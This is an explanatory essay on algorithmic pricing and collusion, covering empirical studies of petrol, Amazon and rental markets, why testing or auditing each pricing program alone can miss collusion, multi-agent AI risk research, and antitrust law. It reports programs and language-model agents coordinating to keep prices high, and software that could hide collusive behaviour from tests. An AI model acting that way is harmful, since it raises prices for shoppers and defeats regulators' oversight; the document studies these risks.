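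Even a complete list of users wouldn't show whether pricing software raised prices, because firms choose when to adopt it. Suppose a petrol station buys the software soon after its nearest rival closes. Its margin would have risen anyway, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute the rise to the software. If the station buys the software in the middle of a price war, the same comparison could wrongly attribute the low prices to the software.

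Higher margins do not prove that competition has weakened. A program that forecasts demand well can raise margins by charging more on busy days, even for a seller with no rivals. The better studies therefore look for effects that appear only where sellers have rivals, or only where those rivals also use pricing software.

### German petrol stations

Germany has unusually good data on petrol prices. Since August 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government transparency unit, and apps and car navigation systems show the prices to drivers. Stations' software can use the same data to track rivals' prices. According to trade publications, pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to German stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the software's arrival to conduct the first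 study of how adopting it affects competition.

They had no list of adopters, so they searched for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's four economists, describe the method in a shorter article that is also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It relies on four kinds of behaviour that the software should change:

- how many times a day the station changes its price;
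- how quickly it responds when a competitor changes price;
- how strongly its price responds to shocks in the price of crude oil;
- how strongly its price responds to local weather.

For each station and each of four behaviours, the economists tested every week as a possible break and picked the one with the sharpest difference between before and after. Because a single break could have many causes, such as a new manager, they counted a station as an adopter only if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test. Some probably met it by coincidence, since the procedure picks a week even for a station where nothing happened. But coincidences should be spread evenly across the whole period, and most of the breaks came in summer 2017, just as the software reached the market.

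Because stations choose when to adopt, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with a station's margin. They chose adoption by the headquarters of the station's brand. Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell, and petrol brands have helped their stations pay for earlier technologies, such as electronic payment. A decision at headquarters affects many stations at once, so it shouldn't depend on whether one of them has just lost a rival or hired a better manager. Headquarters don't announce these decisions, so the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in.

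The instrument would be misleading if a brand changed something else when it introduced the software. For example, headquarters might also tell its stations to stop matching every local price cut, and the estimate would then include the effects of both changes. In the working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tried a different instrument, the quality of local broadband, which cloud-based pricing software needs. The results were similar but somewhat larger. This is a useful check because a brand's pricing policy has little to do with the broadband near any one station.

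Adopting the software raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by roughly 15% on average, but margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. If better forecasting had caused the increase, stations with no local rival should have gained too, so the software had apparently changed how stations competed.

The most informative comparison covers markets with two or three stations. Margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted pricing algorithms than where none had, but they didn't rise where only some had. In the working paper, an increase of similar size came to 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

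The exact percentages depend on which stations count as adopters. The working paper, which used three kinds of behaviour instead of four to identify adopters, put them at about 30% of stations and the average rise in margins at 9%. Both versions found the same contrast between partial and complete adoption, so that contrast deserves more confidence than any single figure.

This contrast is hard to reconcile with the theory that prices rise because one seller reprices faster than another. The theory fits Brown and MacKay's allergy-medicine data well, but it implies that margins should rise when one of two petrol stations installs fast software and fall back once the other does too, which is the opposite of what happened in Germany.

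#### A year's delay

Assad and colleagues report that margins didn't start to rise until about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. If the software had come with a fixed rule for matching rivals' price cuts, margins should have risen within weeks. They take the delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, as Q-learners do in simulations.

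A year is very quick compared with those simulations, where programs needed the equivalent of about 97 years of hourly price changes. Commercial software may learn faster because it trains on past data before it sets any prices. But people can also take a year to learn. Station managers may have noticed that price cuts no longer won them customers, or the software companies may have adjusted their products. The software companies say most customers let the software run without intervening, so the managers are a less likely cause.

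The timing is also based on a short period of data. The working paper's data end in December 2018, so they include about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in the summer of 2017.

Once every station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In two-station markets, the more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The immediate cuts could be punishment in a reward-punishment scheme, or ordinary competition from stations that don't want to lose customers. Nobody has forced petrol stations to cut prices to see how their rivals respond, as experimenters do with simulated sellers, and Clark and Ershov call the response only "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching.

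The German study gives the strongest field support to the view that learning algorithms really collude. Margins rose only when all the local rivals had adopted the algorithms, and rivals responded quickly to price cuts. Margins also rose late, but this does not rule out a failure to learn, since simulated programs that wrongly gave up on price cuts also took thousands of periods to reach high prices.

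The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the industry knows which software each station uses. If neighbouring stations bought the same product, its supplier could have raised prices in ways that independent programs would not. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, partly to distinguish between these possibilities. They say they know of no direct evidence that any software company or petrol brand in the study behaved anticompetitively.

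### Amazon repricers that lead prices back up

Unlike the German study, the economist Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses data from a repricing company that show when Amazon merchants switched on its software. Most sales on Amazon go through the Buy Box, the offer a shopper gets by clicking the main purchase button, and price largely determines which seller wins it. Musolff estimates that a rival's price cut of just 1% can more than halve a seller's sales through the Buy Box.

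Repricers at first made this competition fiercer. Merchants who switched one on lowered their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Repricing companies then developed what Musolff calls resetting strategies, in which undercutting software returns to a high price when it reaches a floor or at a set time, to try to get competitors to raise theirs too. A competitor whose software undercuts the lowest price will do so automatically, just as profnath's undercutting rule followed bordeebook's price up in the fly-book case.

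When a merchant started resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. Musolff's estimates show how gradually both effects developed:

| Days after the change | Merchant's own price after switching on a repricer | Buy Box price after switching on a repricer | Buy Box price after switching on resets |
|---|---|---|---|
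| 0 | −7% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | −14% | −6% | +3% |
| 60 | −15% | −9% | +5% |
| 90 | – | – | +8% |

Merchants choose when to start resetting, so resets may not explain the whole increase. The lowest price in these markets had already risen by about 2% over the previous two months. If that trend had continued, it would account for around 3 percentage points of the 8-point increase after 90 days. In more crowded markets, resetting had a weaker and less consistent effect on competitors, probably because many of them didn't use repricers.

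Musolff's model explains why a resetting seller and an undercutting seller can both profit. The resetting seller chooses the top and bottom of the price cycle and loses sales each time it jumps back up. The undercutting seller follows. If profits fall away equally on either side of the monopoly price, the average price on the way down is exactly the monopoly price. But two undercutting sellers drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetting sellers, because each gains by undercutting the other's cycle. If a share γ of sellers undercut, the rest reset, and sellers meet in random pairs, then

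average price = cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × (monopoly price − cost)

The factor 2γ(1 − γ) is the chance that a pair contains one seller of each kind, and it can't exceed one half. So even if every merchant used a repricer, the average price in this model would be at most halfway between cost and the monopoly price. That would still be a large increase in a market where competition otherwise keeps prices close to cost.

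Merchants enter the rules in popular repricers themselves; the software doesn't learn them. Musolff collected screenshots of the settings. One product, Informed, offers a "Smart Price Reset" that raises the price at the time of day with the fewest past sales. Another, SellerSnap, has a "Yo-Yo" rule that can hold the price at its maximum for 20 minutes in every three hours.

Resetting also doesn't punish anyone. The resetting seller raises its price, and its rival follows because that is the rival's most profitable reply. Musolff calls the outcome tacit collusion, but it fits better with the view that pricing algorithms can raise prices without a reward-punishment scheme. A failure to learn isn't a good explanation either, because people designed these strategies.

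Price cycles are still rare, even on products where at least one merchant uses a repricer. Musolff's test for them is strict, requiring at least seven downward steps in a cycle and at least four cycles in a row. It would also miss two sellers who match each other's prices and settle at the monopoly price. Without good data on costs, their stable prices would look much like competitive ones. On the evidence available, though, repricers have probably lowered prices on Amazon more often than they have raised them.

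### Bol.com and the number of sellers

On Bol.com, the Dutch and Belgian marketplace, the effect of algorithms also depended on the number of sellers. *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021; later published under the same title by Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, 2024) followed about 2,800 popular products for more than two months. Buy Box prices were particularly high when two algorithms competed in a market with a medium number of sellers. With enough competitors, algorithmic sellers competed fiercely and brought the price down.

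Algorithms also lowered prices where a seller had no competitors. Wieting and Sapi suggest that staff can't adjust thousands of prices by hand, so software may correct prices that people had left too high. The working paper on German petrol provides slight evidence of the same benefit, since the highest prices at stations without a local rival fell after those stations adopted algorithms.

Collusion could explain why two algorithms charge more when they compete with each other, and Wieting and Sapi find several price patterns that economists often associate with it. But sellers may also prefer to use algorithms on products that already have healthy margins, so algorithms and high prices could occur together without either causing the other. Simple rules that reset prices or match a rival's could also produce the same prices without any learning. The study therefore provides some evidence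 of collusion but can't rule out these other explanations.

Pricing algorithms may also affect shoppers through sellers' costs. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) considers sellers whose algorithms set both prices and bids for sponsored listings. In its data, the relationship between algorithm use and prices was more favourable to shoppers when they found it harder to search. One possible reason is that the algorithms learn to bid less against each other for advertising, and sellers pass on some of the savings through lower prices. Coordination between algorithms could then benefit shoppers, although the price pattern doesn't prove that the algorithms coordinated.

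### Apartment rents and a shared supplier

Most American landlords who use pricing software buy it from RealPage, which is at the centre of lawsuits over rents. Its products recommend a rent for each flat, and managers reportedly accept 80–90% of the recommendations. YieldStar, one of these products, had one large competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compiled a list of pricing software users from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. They matched it with yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used the software, and all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted it. The list covers 2.42 million flats, close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's disclosures imply, so it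 probably misses few users.

The software could raise or lower rents by helping landlords react to demand, or it could raise them by recommending the rents that maximise its users' joint profit. The two effects should leave different traces:

| Comparison | If the software only tracks demand better | If it coordinates its users |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a recession | Users charge less and have fewer empty flats | Users charge at least as much and have more empty flats |
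| Users and non-users in a boom | Users charge more and have more empty flats | Users charge more and have more empty flats |
| Users in neighbourhoods with more users | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

During the recession of 2008–2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and filled more of their flats. In the recovery, they charged more and had more vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim found the same pattern when they predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in other cities where its management company operated, much as the German study used headquarters. The software helped landlords respond to demand, which benefited tenants in the recession.

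But there were also signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Better tracking of demand can't explain that combination by itself. Calder-Wang and Kim ran a more formal test because unusually high running costs in those neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern.

They estimated how renters in ten cities choose between flats. From this they calculated the markup that would maximise each owner's profit, and the larger markup that would maximise the joint profit of everyone using the same software. Subtracting either markup from the actual rent gives an implied running cost. If the markup is right, this cost shouldn't vary with things that affect only competition, such as how closely rival buildings resemble each other. Between 2009 and 2017, joint-profit markups did significantly better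 on this test than own-profit markups, both for users of YieldStar and for users of LRO. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the difference between the two markups was about $25 per flat per month in 2019. Across the roughly 4.2 million flats whose landlords use the software, that comes to about $1.3 billion a year, less than the $1.5 billion the paper gives. These figures come from comparing two models, not from measuring an increase in rents. They may be too low, since they leave out any rent increases by competing landlords who don't use the software.

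One reason the figure is modest is that renters have other options. Of the households that leave a building in the data because of its rent, about 79% move to rental housing outside the data, such as a house or a small block. Another reason, according to a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, is that when most flats are full, a building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so landlords gain less by not competing for them. According to the same article, a landlord may also leave a flat empty in the hope of finding a better-paying tenant later. Calder-Wang and Kim's test uses a model that leaves out such timing decisions, and they consider this a reasonable approximation for long leases.

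#### What the supplier might be doing

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the algorithms and say they can't determine how coordinated rents arise. The possibilities they list include programs that learned to collude, software written to maximize joint profit, and mistakes such as a demand model that ignores competitors or underestimates how many tenants a higher rent drives away.

The evidence fits a shared supplier better than independent algorithms that learned to collude. Independent learning might have produced coordination between YieldStar and LRO buildings in the same neighbourhood, but the test found no clear sign of it. Yearly data are too coarse to show whether a rent cut ever set off a price war, so there is no direct evidence of punishment.

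A shared software supplier might raise rents without coordinating its customers. RealPage says its software uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate how sensitive demand is to price. Landlords who know more about demand may set different rents even when each pursues only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft from January 2026 by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, sets out a way to separate this effect from collusion.

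Harrington (2024) proposes a test of whether competing firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the same supplier's software. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated, but not if each decided independently. The higher rents in neighbourhoods with more users resemble the coordinated case. But Calder-Wang and Kim warn that they can't fully rule out differences in running costs as the cause, so the pattern isn't enough to show that landlords coordinated their adoption.

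## Why testing each algorithm alone can miss the outcome

In small German petrol markets, margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing algorithms. An inspector who tested each station's software separately, against rivals that set their prices by hand, would probably have found nothing wrong, because the high prices came from the combination of algorithms.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a general version of this for software agents. It constructs two numbered series of agents, each of which is safe when it runs alone.

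An alpha agent and a beta agent are unsafe together exactly when their numbers match. Alpha 3 is safe with beta 4 but unsafe with beta 3, so examining alpha 3 alone cannot show whether it will be safe with another agent. These agents are artificial, and the proof shows only that such pairs exist, not how often they occur.

Testing a pricing program alone is worthwhile because it can reveal a missing price ceiling or an instruction to follow a cartel's price. But passing the test gives little assurance about what the program will do when it interacts with other pricing programs.

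### How each program passes

The rules behind the $23.7 million textbook are the simplest example. Each settles at a sensible price against a rival whose price doesn't change, and prices run away only when the two rules respond to each other. A tester also couldn't spot the danger from one rule's numbers. Prices rise by 4% every round when one seller undercuts its rival by 20% and the rival adds 30%, even though the undercutting rule looks safe by itself. For any rule that multiplies a rival's price by a fixed factor, some other rule will make prices spiral upward. A ceiling is easier to test because it limits the seller's own price whatever the rival does.

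A learning program can look even better. Take the standard duopoly and let a Q-learner practise against a rival that never changes its price. The environment is now stable, so with enough exploration the program finds its most profitable response:

| Rival's fixed price | Price the Q-learner should learn to charge |
|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive price) | 1.47 |
| 1.78 | 1.62 |
| 1.93 (monopoly price) | 1.66 |

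When a Q-learning algorithm is tested alone against a rival whose price is fixed, it matches a competitive price and undercuts a high one. Yet two copies that learn together often settle at 1.78 each, above the competitive price. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) reports a similar test in which the Q-learner also charged the competitive price when its rival's price was fixed at that level.

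A tester could instead take a program that has already learned to keep prices high, switch off its learning and test it against fixed prices. Calvano and colleagues' programs would look like ordinary competitors, because their first response to a price cut was close to the most profitable response. Deng and colleagues' programs let a rival undercut them when their learning was switched off, but a tester would probably attribute that to poor pricing.

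Testing the trained program against a price of 1.78 would reveal that, at that price, it holds its own price instead of undercutting. But the tester would know to try 1.78 only after watching the two programs together.

### Failures that show and failures that pay

Anyone who opened the textbook's Amazon page could see that something had gone wrong. The sellers could also have seen it in their own figures, since nobody would buy the book at $23.7 million. The spiral may have cost buyers nothing, because cheap used copies were still on sale.

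In the standard duopoly, the price of 1.78 is 21% above the competitive level, a gap that no pricing-error rule would flag. A firm that judges its software by profit would see 44% more than the competitive level and conclude that the program works well. Shoppers pay the difference on every purchase, and they can't see what the price would otherwise have been.

Ordinary quality control therefore removes only one of the two failures. A firm that keeps whichever version of its software earns more will soon drop a rule that spirals, but it will keep one that settles at 1.78. A supplier that chooses its default settings by customers' profits will keep that rule too.

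### Reading code and restricting inputs

One alternative to testing a program's behaviour is to inspect its code. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that inspecting the code of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would reveal no intent to collude. Any retaliation is in the numbers the programs learned by playing each other.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that regulators can rely on testing a program on simulated market data. Real inputs are too varied for any test to cover more than a small part of them. A firm could also hide the conditions under which its program colludes, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests.

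Harrington suggested a simpler rule for the standard duopoly, which would prohibit any program that bases its price on a rival's past prices. He didn't propose this for real markets, where sellers have good reasons to watch their rivals. But the rule could fail even in the duopoly. Courthoud trained pairs of Q-learners that saw only their own last price, using five possible prices and stiffer competition than in the original simulations. Over 100 sessions, prices and profits ended closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

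Courthoud then forced one program to cut its price. The rival couldn't detect the cut and kept its own price high. The program that had made the cut in effect punished itself by lowering its price even further and earning less than usual for a few periods, before returning to the high price.

This can happen because the program's table has a row for when it has just charged a low price, and in that row it usually picks an even lower one. A price cut therefore leads to poor profits, and the program learns to avoid cuts. To learn the result of staying at the first lower price, it would have to pick that price at random twice in a row. If it picks at random 1% of the time, it makes two random picks in a row only about once in 10,000 periods, and most of those pairs won't be the same lower price twice.

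Courthoud notes that this fits Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a reward-punishment scheme. But the rival never retaliates, so a seller with better software could undercut it indefinitely. These high prices therefore look more like a failure to learn than collusion. They also don't always arise. Deng and colleagues' Q-learners had similarly limited inputs but priced close to the competitive level. When high prices do arise, no one could detect them from a list of the program's inputs.

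### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that uses records from the live market. In each round, the seller's program logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability it assigned to each possible price. The auditor uses these records to estimate calibrated regret, also called swap regret, which no-swap-regret algorithms keep low. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement price that would have earned the most in those rounds, then adds up the missed profit.

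If two sellers both charge 1.78 in the standard duopoly, each earns 0.322 per round. Either could have earned 0.354 by charging 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.78, so each has a regret of about 0.032 per round. If both charge the competitive price, the regret is zero. The calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so a seller that keeps its price high to avoid retaliation still has regret.

The seller's records don't show how much it would have sold at other prices, so the auditor has to estimate this from the program's experiments. If the program had a 5% chance of charging a certain price, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times. This gives the right answer on average, but only if the program tries every price now and then. Most repricers never do this because they follow fixed rules.

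*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxed this requirement. If the program had no chance of charging a given price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the program might have charged. This is the most the seller could have sold, because raising a price never increases sales. A competitive seller that experiments too little may therefore fail the audit.

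#### What a pass guarantees

If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. Prices may still move together, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, but in simple duopolies average prices become competitive. Testing each algorithm separately is enough here because each seller's sales records already reflect its rivals' prices.

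The guarantee holds only if every seller passes the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that one seller can meet this standard and still share near-monopoly profits with a rival that doesn't meet it. Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival would fail the audit. That is a good answer if every seller must be audited, but a voluntary certificate for one seller would offer much less assurance.

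The audit doesn't certify software, either. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the competitive one runs, so a regulator would have to keep checking new records.

A seller can also fail the audit without colluding. The slower seller in the hand-solved market would have earned slightly more at a lower price if its rival's price had stayed the same. A strict enough audit would fail it, even if it only updates its prices weekly out of habit. Hartline accepts this because nobody can distinguish a deliberate price leader from a seller that charges too much out of ignorance. The audit defines competitive behaviour but not collusion. Regulators could therefore use it without first determining why prices are high, but they would also catch some sellers that simply have bad software.

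#### What a weaker standard lets through

A regulator could use the more familiar measure of regret, which compares a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show what this measure misses in a market with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each shopper values each product at a random number between 0 and 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

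Suppose seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise shoppers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Working through the demand gives these profits:

| Seller 1's pricing | Profit per shopper |
|---|---|
| 0.30 to low-value shoppers, 0.66 to the rest | 0.178 |
| Best single price for everyone, about 0.52 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low-value shoppers, 0.60 to the rest | 0.191 |

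Seller 1 passes the weaker standard because no single price would have earned it more, but it fails the stricter one because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

This problem can arise without special information about shoppers. In the refined version of the audit, Hartline and colleagues prove that a seller can steer a rival that uses a common kind of no-regret algorithm into high prices for a substantial share of rounds. Both sellers earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, and both pass the weaker standard. Two algorithms of this common kind usually compete when they face each other, so the outcome here also depends on which algorithm the seller faces.

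#### Unknown costs and too little data

A regulator rarely knows a seller's exact cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller's regret lowest. Hartline and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the result, using two memoryless Q-learners in the same market. The learners mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, about 0.10 above the competitive prices. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the limit were 0.006, seller 1 would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator allowed for costs as high as 0.3.

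This is because 0.60 would be the right response to 0.65 for a seller whose cost was about 0.26. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable, and that software suppliers could log the costs their customers enter.

The audit also needs a great deal of data. For 95% confidence in that market, with its 19 possible prices and a limit of 0.006, the formula in the refined audit requires about 300 billion rounds, even if the program charges every price at least 5% of the time. That is the worst case, and a million rounds were enough to show the pattern in the simulation. But an ordinary shop could not produce enough data for the formal guarantee, and Hartline and colleagues recommend the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent sales.

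Records from one seller also can't show whether its choices depend on another's. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated auctions in which the unexplained parts of two agents' bids had a small correlation (0.053) when the agents ran on the same language model, and practically none when they ran on different models.

### Retraining one program

Courthoud proposes another test for two Q-learners that have settled on high prices. The tester freezes one and resets the other's exploration, so that it learns again from scratch. In the simulations, the retrained program found a way to earn more, whether or not the programs could see each other's prices. When the rival always charged the competitive price, retraining changed nothing.

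Courthoud treats the extra profit from retraining as a sign of collusion, but the test seems better at finding high prices that result from poor learning. If two sellers both play Pavlov or grim trigger in equilibrium, each is already responding to the other as profitably as it can, so retraining can't raise its profit. Both sellers were already responding as profitably as they could in about half of Calvano and colleagues' sessions at their main setting. The test could therefore pass the most stable collusion and flag the kind that better software would end. The regret audit doesn't have this weakness, because it ignores how the rival would react.

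Courthoud accepts that the retraining test is impractical, because a firm would have to charge random prices for a long time while every rival stopped learning. An easier version retrains the program on one firm's past records, using the most recent result for each price in each situation. When the original programs had been keeping prices high, the retrained one chose more competitive prices. But the results were noisier, and when the programs could see each other's prices, profits did not rise significantly.

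The tests differ in what they require and who could realistically run them:

| Test | What the tester needs | Who could run it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial against a fixed price | The program and a model of demand | Seller, supplier or regulator | High prices that arise only between programs |
| Restriction on inputs | A list of what the program uses | Supplier or regulator | Programs that punish themselves |
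| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities, and a range for its cost | Regulator, with the seller's logs | High prices that a higher cost would justify |
| Retraining against a frozen rival | Control of every program in the market | Researchers, in a simulation | Collusion in which neither seller can do better |
| Retraining on past records | One seller's recent records, with enough experiments | Seller or regulator | The same, and weaker cases hidden by noise |

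In simulations, researchers force a seller to cut its price. Doing this with a live seller would require controlling its prices and seeing how its rivals respond.

Testing the programs together instead would involve many combinations. The 185 products in Calzolari and Hanspach's survey make 17,205 possible pairs, counting each product paired with itself, and each pair could be tested with different settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* argues that high prices last only if somebody chooses both programs' settings with joint profit in mind. If so, a tester would have to examine how the settings were chosen as well as which products were interacting.

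### Pricing cases in research on AI agents

Researchers who study the risks of AI agents cite pricing algorithms as an early example of systems that go wrong when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may get into conflicts that leave them all worse off, and agents that should compete may collude.

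Markets are their main example of collusion. They mention the Amazon textbook in a footnote as "amusing and fortunately harmless", and refer back to it when they discuss feedback loops such as the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

Hammond and colleagues say the German petrol data "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The case better supports their broader point that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. Joint tests would require competing companies to share commercially sensitive systems, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments help arrange them.

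One of their own experiments shows the same problem in language models. They trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which require them to move left. Each model had learned a rule that works in its own country, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

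Later work has taken up the argument. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) lists language-model agents competing in a simulated market as an example of risks from interaction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together in a controlled environment for many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. This is practical when the organisations involved know which agents they will deploy, but sellers in an open market choose their software separately and usually don't disclose it.

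Even testing algorithms together can mislead if the test uses only one arrangement. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which the same agents acted moved approval rates across a range of 59 percentage points for one small model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) predicts that failures from interaction will become more prominent, and says that deliberately trying to provoke failures is particularly difficult with several agents. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found only six papers that bridged AI safety and AI ethics on this theme, fewer than on any other theme it examined.

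The basic argument also applies to agents that do work other than pricing, but the remedies may not. A pricing program makes one kind of decision, and an auditor can estimate what another price would have earned. An agent that negotiates contracts or writes software may have no comparable list of alternatives and no single measure of success.

The regret audit also works only where competition serves the public. In the duopoly with two prices, a pair that charges the low price has no regret, because a seller that switched to the high price alone would earn less. That outcome benefits shoppers, but if the same payoffs described two fishing companies' agents deciding whether to limit their catch, the audit would pass a pair that overfished and fail a pair that limited its catch.

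## Who is answerable when no one agreed to anything

If two firms' pricing programs independently settle on a price of 1.78 in the standard duopoly, the firms have probably not broken cartel law in the United States or the European Union, even if an auditor can prove that the competitive price is 1.473. Cartel law applies to firms that coordinate with each other, and these firms have only installed software and left it running.

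### Why cartel law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms have no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. Both rules require some contact between competitors, directly or through a go-between. Neither stops a firm from watching its rivals' prices and setting its own accordingly.

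It would be hard to write a law against tacit collusion. A shop that leaves its price alone because it expects the shop across the road to match any cut is using the same information and the same kind of reasoning as a shop that competes by cutting its price after the other has done so.

Donald Turner, a legal scholar who later ran the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, added that a court would have no sensible order to give. It couldn't order firms to ignore each other's prices, and if it ordered them to charge less, it would have to say how much less and so become a price regulator. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, disagreed. He argued that a firm makes an offer when it raises its price and its rivals accept by matching it, which forms an agreement like any other.

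US courts have mostly followed Turner. They infer an agreement from parallel prices only if they also see "plus factors", such as an exchange of private data, or conduct that would lose a firm money unless its rivals did the same. Courts have been reluctant to find an agreement even when firms announced their pricing intentions in public, according to *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024).

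### When people agree and software carries it out

People who agree to fix prices are still answerable for it when they use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with his competitors. He had written code that set prices in line with their agreement.

Prosecutors want to apply the same principle to newer tools. Mayer Brown's *Algorithmic Price Fixing After Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) describes a May 2026 speech by Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Antitrust Division, who said that "software cannot launder collusion". He promised criminal cases against competitors who coordinate prices through algorithms or large language models. The department has indicated that engineers, data scientists and product managers, as well as executives, could be personally liable.

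Language-model agents that email each other are a harder case. When Sol and its two rivals settled on a $2.15 floor for drinks, they made an agreement in the ordinary sense, but in a real market their owners might have known nothing about it. Companies generally answer for what their employees do at work, and a court might hold them answerable for their agents too. A criminal conviction would be more difficult, since US law requires intent and a manager may have told the agent only to maximise profit.

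### When competitors share one supplier's software

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on shared pricing software, and both cases involved Rainmaker, a Cendyn product that recommends hotel room rates. Casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used it, and guests in both cities sued. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in April 2026. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*.

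Lawyers call the alleged arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub and its customers are the spokes. Ordinary contracts between a supplier and its customers don't make a cartel, so the plaintiffs also need a "rim", an agreement among the customers themselves. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) traces the different outcomes to three differences between the cases:

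| | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Argument on appeal | The hotels' separate software licences together restrained trade | The hotels agreed with each other through the software |
| Rivals' private data | No claim that one hotel's data shaped another's recommendations | The software allegedly pooled every hotel's current rates and occupancy |
| Following the recommendations | No claim that hotels had to accept them | Hotels allegedly accepted about 90%, and Cendyn discouraged overrides |
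| Result | Dismissed | Goes ahead |

The two rulings are therefore compatible. The Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim before the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information. Neither ruling establishes what Rainmaker does, because at this stage judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they would be a violation.

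The lower court in the Atlantic City case saw no agreement among the hotels, partly because they adopted the software at various times from 2004 to 2018. The Third Circuit gave more weight to the hotels' continuous use of the software than to when each one started, and noted that such tools can change after a firm adopts them. It also refused to make the plaintiffs explain how the algorithm works, since they can't find out until Cendyn has to hand over documents. The hotels needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn allegedly scored them on how often they did so. The Third Circuit thought a recommendation could still serve as an agreed starting point even though the hotels could override it.

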